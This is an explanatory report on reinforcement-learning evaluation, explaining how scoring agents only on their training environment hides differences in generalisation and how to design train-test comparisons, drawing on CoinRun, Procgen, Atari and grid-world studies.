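# How testing reinforcement-learning agents on one environment hides differences in generalisation, and how to design train-test comparisons

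## What does it mean to test a reinforcement-learning agent on its training environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, usually a simulated world such as a video game. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on the screen, and picks an action, such as a joystick movement. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. In the standard model, which the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* lays out, the agent has only the rewards to judge its actions by and is never told which action would have been best.

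One run of the game from start to finish is an episode. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, these days nearly always a neural network that takes in the observation and gives out a probability for each action. The total reward from an episode is the return. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the return is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is simply the score. Researchers who work on Atari games usually train with discounting and then report the plain score, a mismatch that Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, thinks deserves more attention than it gets.

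The running example is a platform game with numbered levels. It resembles CoinRun, which OpenAI's researchers built for experiments and described in *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*. The player runs and jumps past obstacles towards a single coin at the far end. The episode ends when the player hits an obstacle or reaches the coin. Reaching the coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores, so a policy's average return on a level is 10 times its chance of reaching the coin. The levels are made by an algorithm, which is called procedural generation, and each level's number, called its level seed, determines the whole layout.

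Researchers use the word "agent" for both a learning method and the trained policy it produces. A method is a learning algorithm together with its network and settings. Castro describes it as a process that receives an environment and produces a policy. Running a method on the platform game produces one trained agent. Running it again with a different training seed produces another, which may be much worse. The seed is a random number that determines the network's starting weights and the random choices made during training. Few people need a policy for an old arcade game, so research papers mostly make claims about methods.

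Both a policy and the method that trains it can overfit, fitting their training conditions so closely that they fail elsewhere. In 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues gave the two cases separate names in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They called overfitting by the policy data overfitting. Environment overfitting occurs when a designer tailors a method so closely to the environment used to score it that the method does poorly on others it was meant for. Their extreme example uses Mountain Car, a classic exercise with a well-known best policy. A "learning algorithm" that contains this policy from the start will beat every competitor that has to learn.

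### How scoring on the training task became the custom

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, it is standard to test the program on examples it wasn't trained on. A program that learns to name the animals in photographs, for instance, is scored on new photographs. If it were scored on its training photographs, it could get a perfect score by storing each one with its label. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) observed in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* that reinforcement-learning researchers commonly reported results on the same task the agent had trained on.

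The best-known case is the Arcade Learning Environment, a software interface to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tuned their methods on five training games and then evaluated them on fifty test games. Each method learned every game from scratch, including the test games. It played 5,000 training episodes and then 500 evaluation episodes of the same game with learning switched off, and the reported score was the average over 30 such trials. No trained policy was therefore evaluated on a game it had not practised. The split was still a fair test of the methods, and it showed that DISCO, which tries to identify objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but dropped sharply on the other fifty.

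Later work still scored agents on the game they had trained on, and often dropped the split between games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced neural networks trained directly on the screen image, tracked progress by periodically computing the average score during training. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) evaluated each trained agent on 30 episodes of its own training game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reported that some groups were choosing settings on the entire suite of games and others were tuning them for each game. Machado and colleagues argued for restoring the split, but they recommended scoring agents by their average over the last episodes of training, with no separate test phase, because they wanted to favour methods that improve steadily.

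The same happened in simulated robot control, where the environments are physics simulations, many built with a program called MuJoCo. In one, Reacher, an arm with two links must touch a goal point. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) found that the usual training and testing conditions for such tasks were so limited that the resulting policies worked only along a narrow path of movement. Very simple linear policies could compete with neural networks on the standard scores. Training from a wide range of starting positions produced policies that recovered from large pushes.

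Why did a field that knew about test sets do without them? Part of the answer lies in the original conception of the problem. An agent that learns while it acts earns its rewards during learning, so, as the 1996 survey notes, evaluation often runs alongside learning and there is no natural moment for an exam. The larger reason is the simulator. Supervised learning works from a fixed stock of data, and a program can memorise the stock. A simulator hands out new episodes without limit, so Whiteson and colleagues could write in 2011 that data overfitting was typically no concern: fresh data for each evaluation took care of it. (They worried about the designers instead, who could use the same unlimited supply to tune a method until little about the test remained uncertain.)

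Fresh episodes differ less from training episodes than they might seem to. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) pointed out in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that a simulator is a finite program whose only source of noise is its random seed. With a fixed seed and enough training, a method will exhaust the variety the simulator can produce, and memorisation becomes hard to avoid.

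Researchers probably also tested agents on their training environment because learning the training task was already hard enough. In the 2012 Atari results, learning agents beat crude baselines, such as pressing one button throughout, in only 40 of 55 games. In Tennis, the best policy was in effect to avoid playing. It would have been premature to ask how such agents would cope with an altered game. Testing on separate environments still faces a practical obstacle, because someone who wants to control one particular physical system has no collection of similar systems to practise on. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the field has no standard counterpart to cross-validation, the supervised-learning routine of repeatedly holding back part of the data for testing.

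The custom of testing agents on their training environment has weakened but persists. Castro reports that separate sets of games for tuning and for evaluation have become less common, and recommends that the two sets share no games. Researchers have also built benchmarks specifically to measure generalisation. *Building2Building* (2026) lists the main ones, including Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated video games, and Meta-World, a set of 50 robot manipulation tasks. It also warns that years of evaluation on the same few benchmarks may produce methods that overfit those too.

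### A family of levels, stated formally

To compare training and test conditions precisely, we need a notation for a whole collection of levels. The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a single environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a rule for the reward and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

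In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) added a context to the Markov decision process. Their motivating example was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device. These stay fixed during a visit, so they treated each kind of visitor as a separate decision process and combined the processes in one model. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a version of this model as a common framework for describing generalisation tests. In the platform game, the context $c$ is the level. The environment draws a level from a distribution $p(c)$ at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends.

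Let $R(\pi, c)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ on level $c$. The policy's score on the whole family is its expected return over levels:

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[R(\pi, c)\big].$$

Suppose there are four equally likely levels, and a policy reaches the coin on them with probability 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Its average returns are 10, 8, 5 and 1 points, and its score on the family is their mean, 6.

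Testing on a single environment is the special case in which $p(c)$ puts all its weight on one level. If that level is level 1, the same policy gets a perfect score of 10, and its performance on the other three levels does not affect the score.

A train-test comparison uses two sets of levels, $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$. The distribution for each set gives levels outside it probability zero and rescales the original probabilities of the rest to total 1. The policy learns on the first set and is then scored on both. With levels 1 and 2 for training and levels 3 and 4 for testing, the policy above scores 9 in training and 3 on the test. The generalisation gap is the difference between these scores, and it is always zero when both sets are the same, whatever the policy has learned. In Procgen's standard protocol, for example, a method trains on 200 fixed levels of a game and is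 then tested on the full range of levels that the game can generate.

Kirk and colleagues require the test to be zero-shot, meaning that the policy gets no further learning on the new levels. In 2011, Whiteson and colleagues proposed a test that also drew environments from a distribution, but it let the agent learn in the environment it was scored on. One of their examples was a simulated helicopter that must hover in a wind of unknown speed and adjust as it flies. In the platform game, their test would let the method practise on level 501, whereas a zero-shot test would run the finished policy there and count the coins it collects. The first procedure measures how well a method learns in new places, and the second measures how well the policy it has already produced performs in them. The rest of the report is mainly about zero-shot tests, in which methods that look equal on their training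 levels can still perform differently on new ones.

### Three things called "generalisation"

A policy that has mastered level 7 of the platform game may still meet something new there, because an enemy may move at random or the game may register a jump one frame late. Coping with new random events in the same level is the weakest of the three abilities called generalisation. The early Atari games did not test even that, because the emulator was deterministic, so the same button presses always led to the same result. Machado and colleagues showed how much this mattered with a deliberately crude algorithm, the Brute, which records the action sequences it has tried and replays the best one. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, the neural-network method that had made the benchmark famous. When they made the game repeat the previous action with probability 0.25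 at every step, a change they called sticky actions, the Brute fell to 308 points and DQN only to 3,123.

Sticky actions have since become common in Atari protocols. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* used another remedy, starting test episodes from 100 points taken from a human professional's play. Machado and colleagues objected that the game is still deterministic after the starting point, so methods like the Brute still do well.

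New levels of the same kind are a harder test. The game's rules and appearance stay the same and only the layout changes, so formally the policy faces a new $c$ from the same family. Justesen and colleagues trained agents on one level of a simplified Zelda, in which the player must find a key and leave through a door. The agents averaged 6.97 points out of a possible 8 on that level. On the other four human-designed levels they averaged between −0.58 and 0.07, and on three of the four they did worse than an agent that acted at random. Adding random events to the training level would not have exposed this failure, because the walls would have stayed in the same place.

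A change far smaller than a new map can also sharply reduce an agent's reward. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues tested an agent on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in the line segments of a grid. They filled in one segment before the start, which left the agent slightly closer to finishing than usual, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. They call what a test in the training environment measures "repetition" and rank it as the weakest form of generalisation.

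In the third sense, the test changes the game's rules or appearance, for example by halving gravity or turning the coin blue. The test levels then come from outside the family that supplied the training levels. A drop in score is hard to interpret, because the altered game may just be harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, dealt with this by changing Atari games in ways that made them easier or left their difficulty about the same. In their version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the cars stand still. In their Pong, the opponent's paddle freezes whenever the ball flies towards the agent. Human players coped with such changes, but every type of agent in the study lost a significant part of its score over the full set of variations. This can happen when agents rely on a shortcut. In Pong,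 the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents had learned to read the ball's height from the paddle, which works perfectly in the original game but fails when the paddle freezes. The size of the loss varied. One type of agent that works with a list of objects instead of raw pixels lost about 20%, and IMPALA, another type of agent, still averaged above the human expert level on the variations.

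Which of the three senses applies depends on how the designer describes the environment. In a simulated throwing task that Zhang and colleagues used, the random seed determines the target box's position. They counted a new position as variation within the task, but by the definition above it is a new level, because the box stays in place for the whole episode. Kirk and colleagues settle such cases with the convention that chance events within an episode always remain random and are not part of the context. Similarly, a blue coin is a changed appearance if every training coin was yellow, but just another level if the generator varies the colour. An agent that generalises in one sense may not generalise in another. Kirk and colleagues think it unlikely that any method can improve generalisation in every setting, and expect that gains in some settings could reduce performance in others.

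## How can two methods tie on one environment and differ on new ones?

A policy's return on a level depends only on what the policy does in the situations it meets there. Suppose $\pi'$ behaves like $\pi$ on every observation $\pi$ can encounter on level $c$, and differently on all others. Both policies start the level in the same place and pick their first action with the same probabilities, so they are equally likely to reach each next observation, and the same holds at every later step. Therefore $R(\pi', c) = R(\pi, c)$ exactly, no matter how $\pi'$ behaves on the other observations.

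A new level contains observations that aren't on the list, and there the two policies may act quite differently. (Equal scores prove even less than this, since two policies can also take different routes through the same level and collect the same reward.)

A trained network produces an action for every observation, including those that never affected its return and for which the rewards gave no guidance. Its actions for these observations depend on the network's structure, the places the agent happened to visit while learning, and chance. Two methods can therefore get the same score on the training level even if their policies behave systematically differently on new levels.

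### A corridor with three gates

A toy example shows how large the difference can be. An agent walks along a corridor with three gates, each with an upper and a lower door. One door is locked, and a lamp shines over the other. The agent can step forward, try the upper door or try the lower door, and an action that doesn't apply where it stands does nothing. The episode ends with a return of 0 if the agent tries a locked door, or 1 if it gets through the third gate. Each gate requires one step forward to reach it and one action to go through a door, so a successful run needs six actions. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible layouts. In the training layout, the unlocked doors are upper, lower, upper.

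One policy goes through whichever door has the lamp. Another ignores what it sees and repeats a memorised sequence of actions: forward, upper, forward, lower, forward, upper. Both score 1 on the training layout. On each of the other seven layouts, the first policy still scores 1, while the second runs into a locked door and scores 0. If all eight layouts are equally likely, the first policy's expected return is 1 and the second's is 1/8.

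One more policy ignores the lamp, recognises which gate it has reached and tries the door that worked there in training. Another follows the lamp but picks the wrong door 5% of the time, so it gets through all three gates with probability $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$. The table also has a column for random noise, where each action has a 0.1 probability of failing and leaving the agent where it was.

| Policy | Training layout | Training layout with noise | Seven other layouts | All eight layouts |
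|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the lamp, 5% errors | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Memorised door for each gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Memorised sequence | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.125 |

The careless lamp-follower scores lower than both memorisers on the training layout, so a researcher who tested only there would wrongly rank it below them. Adding noise to the training layout reveals the weakness of the memorised sequence, which needs all six of its actions to work and so succeeds with probability $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. Noise doesn't reveal the weakness of the policy that memorised a door for each gate, because that policy tries the same door again after a failed action.

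We can also count the policies that get a perfect training score. Suppose a policy can see which gate it is at and where the lamp is. There are then six possible observations at the gates, and the training layout contains three of them. A perfect score requires the right door in those three but doesn't depend on the choices in the other three, so $2^3 = 8$ policies tie. Each unseen case that a policy gets wrong halves the share of layouts it can get through, so a policy that gets $k$ of the three right has an expected return of $(1/2)^{3-k}$ over all layouts. One of the eight tied policies scores 1, three score 0.5, three score 0.25 and one scores 0.125.

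Ordinary training can produce something close to the memorisation that Machado and colleagues built into the Brute on purpose. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) analysed networks with memory that had learned deterministic Atari games. After pruning, every policy in the study reduced to an open-loop controller, which plays its actions without using the screen. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had suggested that observations played a key part in such policies. The analysis gave no clear picture in some larger environments, where the researchers suspected that the policies might store many such sequences and pick the one whose stored observations best match the current screen.

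### Both methods reach the ceiling

When two methods both earn the highest possible return in training, the training score can't distinguish them. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) give a clear example in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using mazes in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. They fixed the best possible return at 2.1 in every maze and compared two kinds of network. A multi-layer perceptron connects every unit to every part of the picture, so it has to learn the value of an object separately for each position. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so what it learns about an object in one corner also applies in the others.

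| Training mazes | Perceptron, training | Convolutional, training | Perceptron, new mazes | Convolutional, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Each figure is an average over the three best agents of its kind, with no measure of spread, so a difference of 0.2 in a single row could be due to chance. But the convolutional network does better on new mazes in all four rows, and the training columns don't show this advantage.

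The ranking in training can even reverse on new mazes. In another condition, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability 0.2 in the training mazes, which gave the networks something arbitrary to memorise. With 10,000 such mazes, the perceptron did slightly better in training (1.7 against 1.6) and slightly worse on new, unflipped mazes (1.4 against 1.5). A plausible explanation for these small differences is that the perceptron is better at memorising exceptions but worse at learning the rule.

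Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the training mazes was not enough to reveal overfitting. Agents trained on 10 mazes did far worse on new mazes than agents trained on 10,000, but the two groups scored almost the same on their training mazes with sticky actions, whatever the probability of repeating an action. Random starting positions also did little to separate them. The agents behaved like the policy that memorised a door for each gate. They could recover from a small disturbance in a familiar maze, but this had little to do with whether they could solve a new one.

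Two methods can tie at the maximum training score even without neural networks. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced such a tie on a 5 × 5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and has to reach an adjacent corner. Arriving earns 2 points and every other move loses 0.04, so the best route takes four moves and returns 1.88. At test time the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, and the best route takes eight moves and returns 1.72. A policy that walks in circles until the 250-step limit gets −10.

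Both methods in the comparison use Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow each move $a$ from each square $s$. They differ only in how they explore, that is, in when they try moves that don't currently look best. The "greedy" method makes a random move with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the move with the highest estimate. The other method, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", always makes the move with the largest value of

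$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has made that move from that square, $t$ is the total number of steps so far and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for moves the agent has rarely tried, so the method keeps going back to neglected parts of the grid.

Jiang and colleagues tried ten settings of each method, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes per setting. Both methods quickly reached the optimal return from the training start. From the test start, UCB reliably found the best route, while the greedy method did much worse on average and varied widely between runs. The methods tied in training because the best training route runs along a single edge of the grid, so the training return doesn't depend on what the table contains for the rest. UCB fills in the rest anyway. The researchers chose each method's setting by its test return, which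 would normally be a flaw, but here it meant the greedy method was judged at its best setting. With that setting, it made 90% of its moves at random and still had a clearly lower test return than UCB.

They found similar results on a 7 × 7 grid where the starting position stayed the same but a gust of wind, absent in training, could blow the agent off course. Exploration doesn't fully explain the difference, because two other methods with simple exploration, which learn from whole episodes rather than single steps, did better than the greedy method and worse than UCB.

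### The designer does the adapting

The ability to adjust to an environment without help can make a method valuable, but it may give no advantage on a single environment, because the designer can make the adjustment by hand before the test. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, complained that researchers usually tuned a method to each problem and reported the version that did best. The published score then doesn't reflect the effort spent on tuning, and readers can't tell how the method would do on a similar problem without tuning.

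Whiteson and colleagues made the complaint more exact in their 2011 paper, which named data overfitting and environment overfitting. They start from a target distribution, which is the conditions a method is meant for, weighted by how likely each is. They call it evaluation overfitting when a method does well in the evaluation but not on the target distribution. Fresh data from one environment, the usual cure for data overfitting, doesn't help when the target is a range of environments. They reason as if designers cared only about the score, but stress that real bias is mostly unintentional. A test that a selfish designer can't exploit also frees honest designers from worrying about their own biases.

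The experiment used tile coding, a way of storing what an agent has learned when its observations are continuous numbers, such as a car's position and speed. Tile coding divides the range of each number into intervals and keeps a learned weight for each interval or combination of intervals, called a tile. The agent usually has several overlapping grids of tiles. In simple versions, the designer has to supply the range. Suppose a variable runs from 0 to 2. If the designer knows this and uses 16 intervals, each is 0.125 wide. If the designer doesn't know the range and allows for 0 to 200, each is 12.5 wide, and the agent can't tell any of the variable's real values apart.

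The range-adaptive tile coder finds the range of observations by itself. When an observation falls outside the range seen so far, the coder stretches its grid to cover the new value. It then moves each old tile's weight to the new tile that covers the old tile's centre. If several old weights land on the same new tile, it averages them.

The adaptive grid's advantage would be hard to show in ordinary Mountain Car. A designer can look up the range of positions and speeds, or find it in a few trial runs, and type it in. A fixed grid with the right range should then do at least as well as the adaptive one. Whiteson and colleagues therefore built families of environments from three standard exercises: Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley; Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing itself up; and Puddle World, where the agent has to reach a goal without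 going through puddles. Environments in a family differed in their amount of random disturbance and in whether the starting state was fixed or random. Most importantly, the researchers scaled, shifted, inverted or bent the observations differently in each environment, so that the ranges varied widely.

They compared three families of agents:

- The adaptive agents knew nothing about the ranges and used the range-adaptive tile coder.
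- The baseline agents used a fixed range for each variable, just wide enough to cover every environment in the experiment.
- The "cheater" agents also used fixed ranges, but received the true ones for whichever environment they were in.

Every family got the same amount of tuning. Each had 3,024 candidate settings, which were the combinations of 7 learning rates, 9 values of a parameter that controls how far back the agent spreads credit for a reward, 4 grid counts, 4 interval counts and 3 tile arrangements. Each candidate ran once for 70,000 steps in each of 25 tuning environments. In each family, the candidate with the highest average reward per completed episode then ran once in each of 100 new environments.

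The baseline did poorly. The adaptive agents beat it by a statistically significant margin in all three exercises and roughly matched the cheaters, which had been given the answer. Counting how often one agent outscored another in the same environment led to the same conclusions, and this method avoids averaging scores on different scales.

Whiteson and colleagues said openly that they had designed the distribution of environments to favour the adaptive approach. They wanted to show that a test on many environments can detect an advantage that a test on one can't, not to recommend the range-adaptive coder. One constructed case is enough for that, but it doesn't show how often such advantages go unseen in practice. They also failed to find a difference between the adaptive agents and the cheaters, which doesn't prove that the two are equal. The experiment wasn't a zero-shot test either, because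 the agents went on learning in their test environments. Still, whenever designers can replace an adaptive part of a method with a number they have looked up for one environment, a score on that environment will make the adaptive part look useless.

### A regulariser has nothing to gain

A regulariser is an addition to training that discourages a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training data. For example, L2 regularisation penalises large weights, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. These techniques are meant to improve results on new data, but they often make results on the training data somewhat worse.

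For the L2 penalty, a short derivation shows why. Let $R_{\text{train}}(\theta)$ be the training return of a network with weights $\theta$. Training with the penalty aims to maximise

$$R_{\text{train}}(\theta) - \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $\theta_\lambda$ be the weights that maximise this expression, and $\theta^*$ the weights that maximise the training return alone. Then $R_{\text{train}}(\theta_\lambda) \le R_{\text{train}}(\theta^*)$, simply because nothing can exceed the maximum. With perfect optimisation, then, the penalised method can at best tie on the training score. Real optimisation is far from perfect, and a regulariser sometimes helps training along, so this isn't a law about actual experiments. But it does mean that a researcher who chooses $\lambda$ by the training score will tend to push it towards zero.

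In the CoinRun paper, OpenAI's researchers suspected that regularisation, routine in supervised learning, was rare in deep reinforcement learning because it offers "no perceivable benefits" when the training and test sets are the same. This is a good guess, but they didn't survey their colleagues' reasons. In their own experiments, agents with dropout took longer to converge, and the researchers trained them for 512 million steps instead of the 256 million they used with the L2 penalty. Both techniques noticeably narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and held-out levels.

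Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) reached a similar conclusion using Atari games in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. They trained DQN in one mode of a game, tested it in other modes, which are variants of the same game, and found evidence that it specialised too narrowly in the training mode. Dropout and the L2 penalty helped it learn more general features, which a new agent could reuse to learn a related mode faster. This benefit concerns further learning, not zero-shot play, but a score from the training mode would not have shown it either.

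### DQN and PPO on a single level

Jiang and colleagues also compared two of the best-known methods, DQN and PPO, on a single level. DQN is a value-based method, which means it estimates how much reward will follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. When agents train on many Procgen levels and are then tested on new ones, value-based methods have generally done worse than methods like PPO.

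DQN might have lagged because it learns each level more slowly, with small delays adding up over hundreds of levels. To check this, the researchers trained both methods on a single level from each Procgen game. Average scores were about equal, and DQN usually learned slightly faster. They concluded that slow learning on individual levels wasn't a major cause of the lag.

This check was meant to rule out an explanation, but it is also an example of a misleading tie, since anyone comparing DQN and PPO on single levels would have seen little difference between them. As evidence of a tie, it has two weaknesses. It used only three training seeds, and its average covers only the ten of sixteen games on which both methods scored above 0.5. That filter favours a tie because it excludes any game where one method succeeded and the other failed.

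There is a further complication. A method that does well on one level and badly on many may have trouble learning many levels at once, which is a different problem from failing on unseen ones. Jiang and colleagues developed a value-based method of their own, EDE, that explores more thoroughly. In Miner, one of the Procgen games, it averaged 1.1 points on its training levels, against 11.7 for PPO. A generalisation gap can't explain that, since EDE never mastered the training levels in the first place. (In other games EDE did very well. In Bigfish it scored 22.1 on new levels and PPO 3.7.)

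The same paper's results for Climber, another Procgen game, show a cleaner tie. Two successors of PPO, PPG and IDAAC, both averaged 10.2 on the training levels, but on new levels PPG fell to 2.8 and IDAAC only to 8.3. Each figure comes from five runs, and the difference on new levels is many times the spread between runs. IDAAC's settings were tuned for each game, so the comparison isn't quite even, but the two methods still tied on the training levels.

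Training scores can sometimes be a good guide to performance on new levels. Jiang and colleagues ranked seven methods by training score and by test score in each Procgen game, and in many games the two rankings agreed closely. Most of the games where the rankings ran in opposite directions were ones that the methods had nearly mastered or ones where hardly any had made progress. This is roughly what the ceiling argument predicts, if it is extended to scores bunched at the bottom, which don't separate methods either. All seven methods descend from PPO, however, and the researchers expected value-based methods to behave differently.

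### When one environment is the whole target

An engineer might object that differences in generalisation don't matter if the agent will only ever work in the environment it trained in. A controller for one machine doesn't need to run any other, so testing it elsewhere would penalise it for a limitation that doesn't affect its work.

Whiteson and colleagues answered this in 2011 by distinguishing fitting from overfitting. Fitting means tailoring a method to its target distribution at the expense of everything outside it, while overfitting means tailoring the method to the evaluation at the expense of the target. By these definitions, fitting is always good, overfitting is always bad, and testing on one environment is right exactly when that environment is the whole target. The definitions don't determine how broad the target should be, but they do require anyone reporting a score to specify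 it.

In practice, a target that looks like one environment often includes several. A robot that will work only in one warehouse still has to handle wet floors, new packaging and worn wheels. If those conditions didn't occur in training, the warehouse is a family of environments. Whiteson and colleagues argued that a target with only one environment hardly calls for reinforcement learning. Learning reduces uncertainty about which environment the agent is in. If there is only one and it is known, there is no such uncertainty, so the designer could use planning methods to calculate a good policy from the known rules.

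Recent work shows that the last step is too strong. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to a language model while it works on one scientific or engineering problem. One problem was to write the fastest possible program for a certain calculation on a graphics chip. The rules are fully known, and a computer can time any candidate program, but nobody can calculate the best program from the rules. The model made 512 attempts at each of 50 training steps and learned from the results. On one type of chip, its best program ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. A typical training run costs roughly $500.

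Yuksekgonul and colleagues want one excellent solution to one problem, and the policy is only a means of finding it, so a held-out test of the trained policy would be pointless. Even the average return on the training problem is the wrong score, because a policy that usually fails is fine if it breaks the record once. But their claim about the method covers more than one problem, so they tried the same approach in mathematics, chip programming, algorithm contests and biology, and reported every problem they attempted. A single environment can thus be the right test of a solution or a policy, but the method that produced it still needs testing on several.

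## What did unseen levels reveal that training scores did not?

Experiments on small grids and corridors can prove that two methods may score the same in training and differ elsewhere, but they can't show how much this matters when a neural network learns a whole video game from the screen. OpenAI's researchers measured the effect with CoinRun, the game behind the running example. Its level generator draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles. Existing methods can learn the game almost perfectly given enough levels and training, so a poor score on new levels can't simply mean that the game is too hard.

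The researchers trained agents with PPO on nine training sets. Eight contained between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth had no limit and used a new level seed for every episode, so an agent met about 2 million different levels during training. All agents trained for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels replayed each one more often. The researchers then ran each trained policy, with no further learning, for 10,000 episodes on levels from its training set and 10,000 on levels it had never seen. They ran the whole experiment five times, generating new training sets each time.

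They also compared two networks. Nature-CNN is a small network with three convolutional layers, best known from DQN. IMPALA-CNN is a deeper network from IMPALA, the agent that later kept an above-human average on altered Atari games. The table gives the percentage of levels each network solved.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
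|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 99.39 | 66.79 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 99.16 | 70.54 | 80.25 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 97.70 | 78.35 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 98.04 | 87.58 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 98.11 | 90.04 | 98.29 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solve over 99% of their training levels and about two thirds of the new ones. (OpenAI's researchers wrote that IMPALA-CNN did better on new levels with every training set, but their figures for 100 levels show a tie.) With 500 levels, the networks' training scores differ by only 1.3 percentage points, which would seem trivial on its own, but IMPALA-CNN's success rate on new levels is almost 10 points higher.

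### Too few levels, or too many

Testing on held-out levels doesn't always separate methods. When trained on 100 levels, the two networks tied on unseen levels, just as they had on the training levels. This is probably because 100 levels are so easy to memorise that neither network gained much by learning anything general, and both learned simple behaviours that happen to clear the easier levels. A researcher who held out levels properly but trained on only 100 would have concluded that the choice of network makes no difference.

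When the training set is very large, training scores miss little of IMPALA-CNN's advantage on new levels. Its lead on new levels minus its lead on training levels is about zero with 100 training levels, between 8 and 10 points with 500 to 4,000, and under 2 points with 16,000 or more. In the unlimited case, nearly every training level is new to the agent, so the training score also measures generalisation.

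OpenAI's researchers thought that training on an unlimited supply of levels was a reasonable substitute for testing on held-out ones, but not the best, because how fast an agent learns in that setup depends partly on settings such as the learning rate. Well-chosen settings may speed up training without making the policy more general. The researchers preferred to train on a fixed set of levels, and used 500 for most of their later comparisons.

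The right number of training levels depends on the game. In RandomMazes, another of their environments, the agent has to find its way through mazes up to 25 cells wide while seeing only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it. IMPALA-CNN, with a memory component added, trained on 16,000 mazes and solved 99.2% of them, but only 87.5% of new ones. The same number of levels had almost closed the gap in CoinRun, whereas in RandomMazes it closed only at about 128,000. Anyone setting up a comparison in a new environment therefore needs a pilot experiment with several training-set sizes, to find the range where test scores have started to climb but haven't yet caught up with training scores.

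### Regularisation, masked pictures and random actions

With 500 training levels, IMPALA-CNN solved about 99% of its training levels and 80% of new ones. Improving the method could therefore raise the training score by at most about one point, but the test score by up to 20. This made the setting good for testing techniques meant to improve generalisation.

The L2 penalty helped more than dropout. OpenAI's researchers found the best results with a penalty strength of 0.0001 and with dropout switching off a tenth of the units. They also tried data augmentation, covering parts of each picture with randomly coloured rectangles so that the agent couldn't rely on any one patch of the screen. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard range, also raised test scores. Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and the L2 penalty did only slightly better than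 using any one of them alone, perhaps because all three counter the same cause of overfitting.

Two ways of making the agent's actions more random during training each improved performance on new levels more than the other techniques did. One replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one in a certain share of steps. The other increased the entropy bonus, a term in PPO's objective that rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities spread out. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the agents with extra randomness trained for 512 million steps and those with the L2 penalty for 256 million. The researchers expected the benefit to vary a lot between environments and to be smaller in games that already have many chance events.

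### Sixteen games instead of one

Results from one game are weak evidence for general conclusions. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) followed up with Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes a version of CoinRun, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The games all use the same image size and the same 15 actions, but they require different skills, such as dodging, shooting and finding a way through a maze. The generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear.

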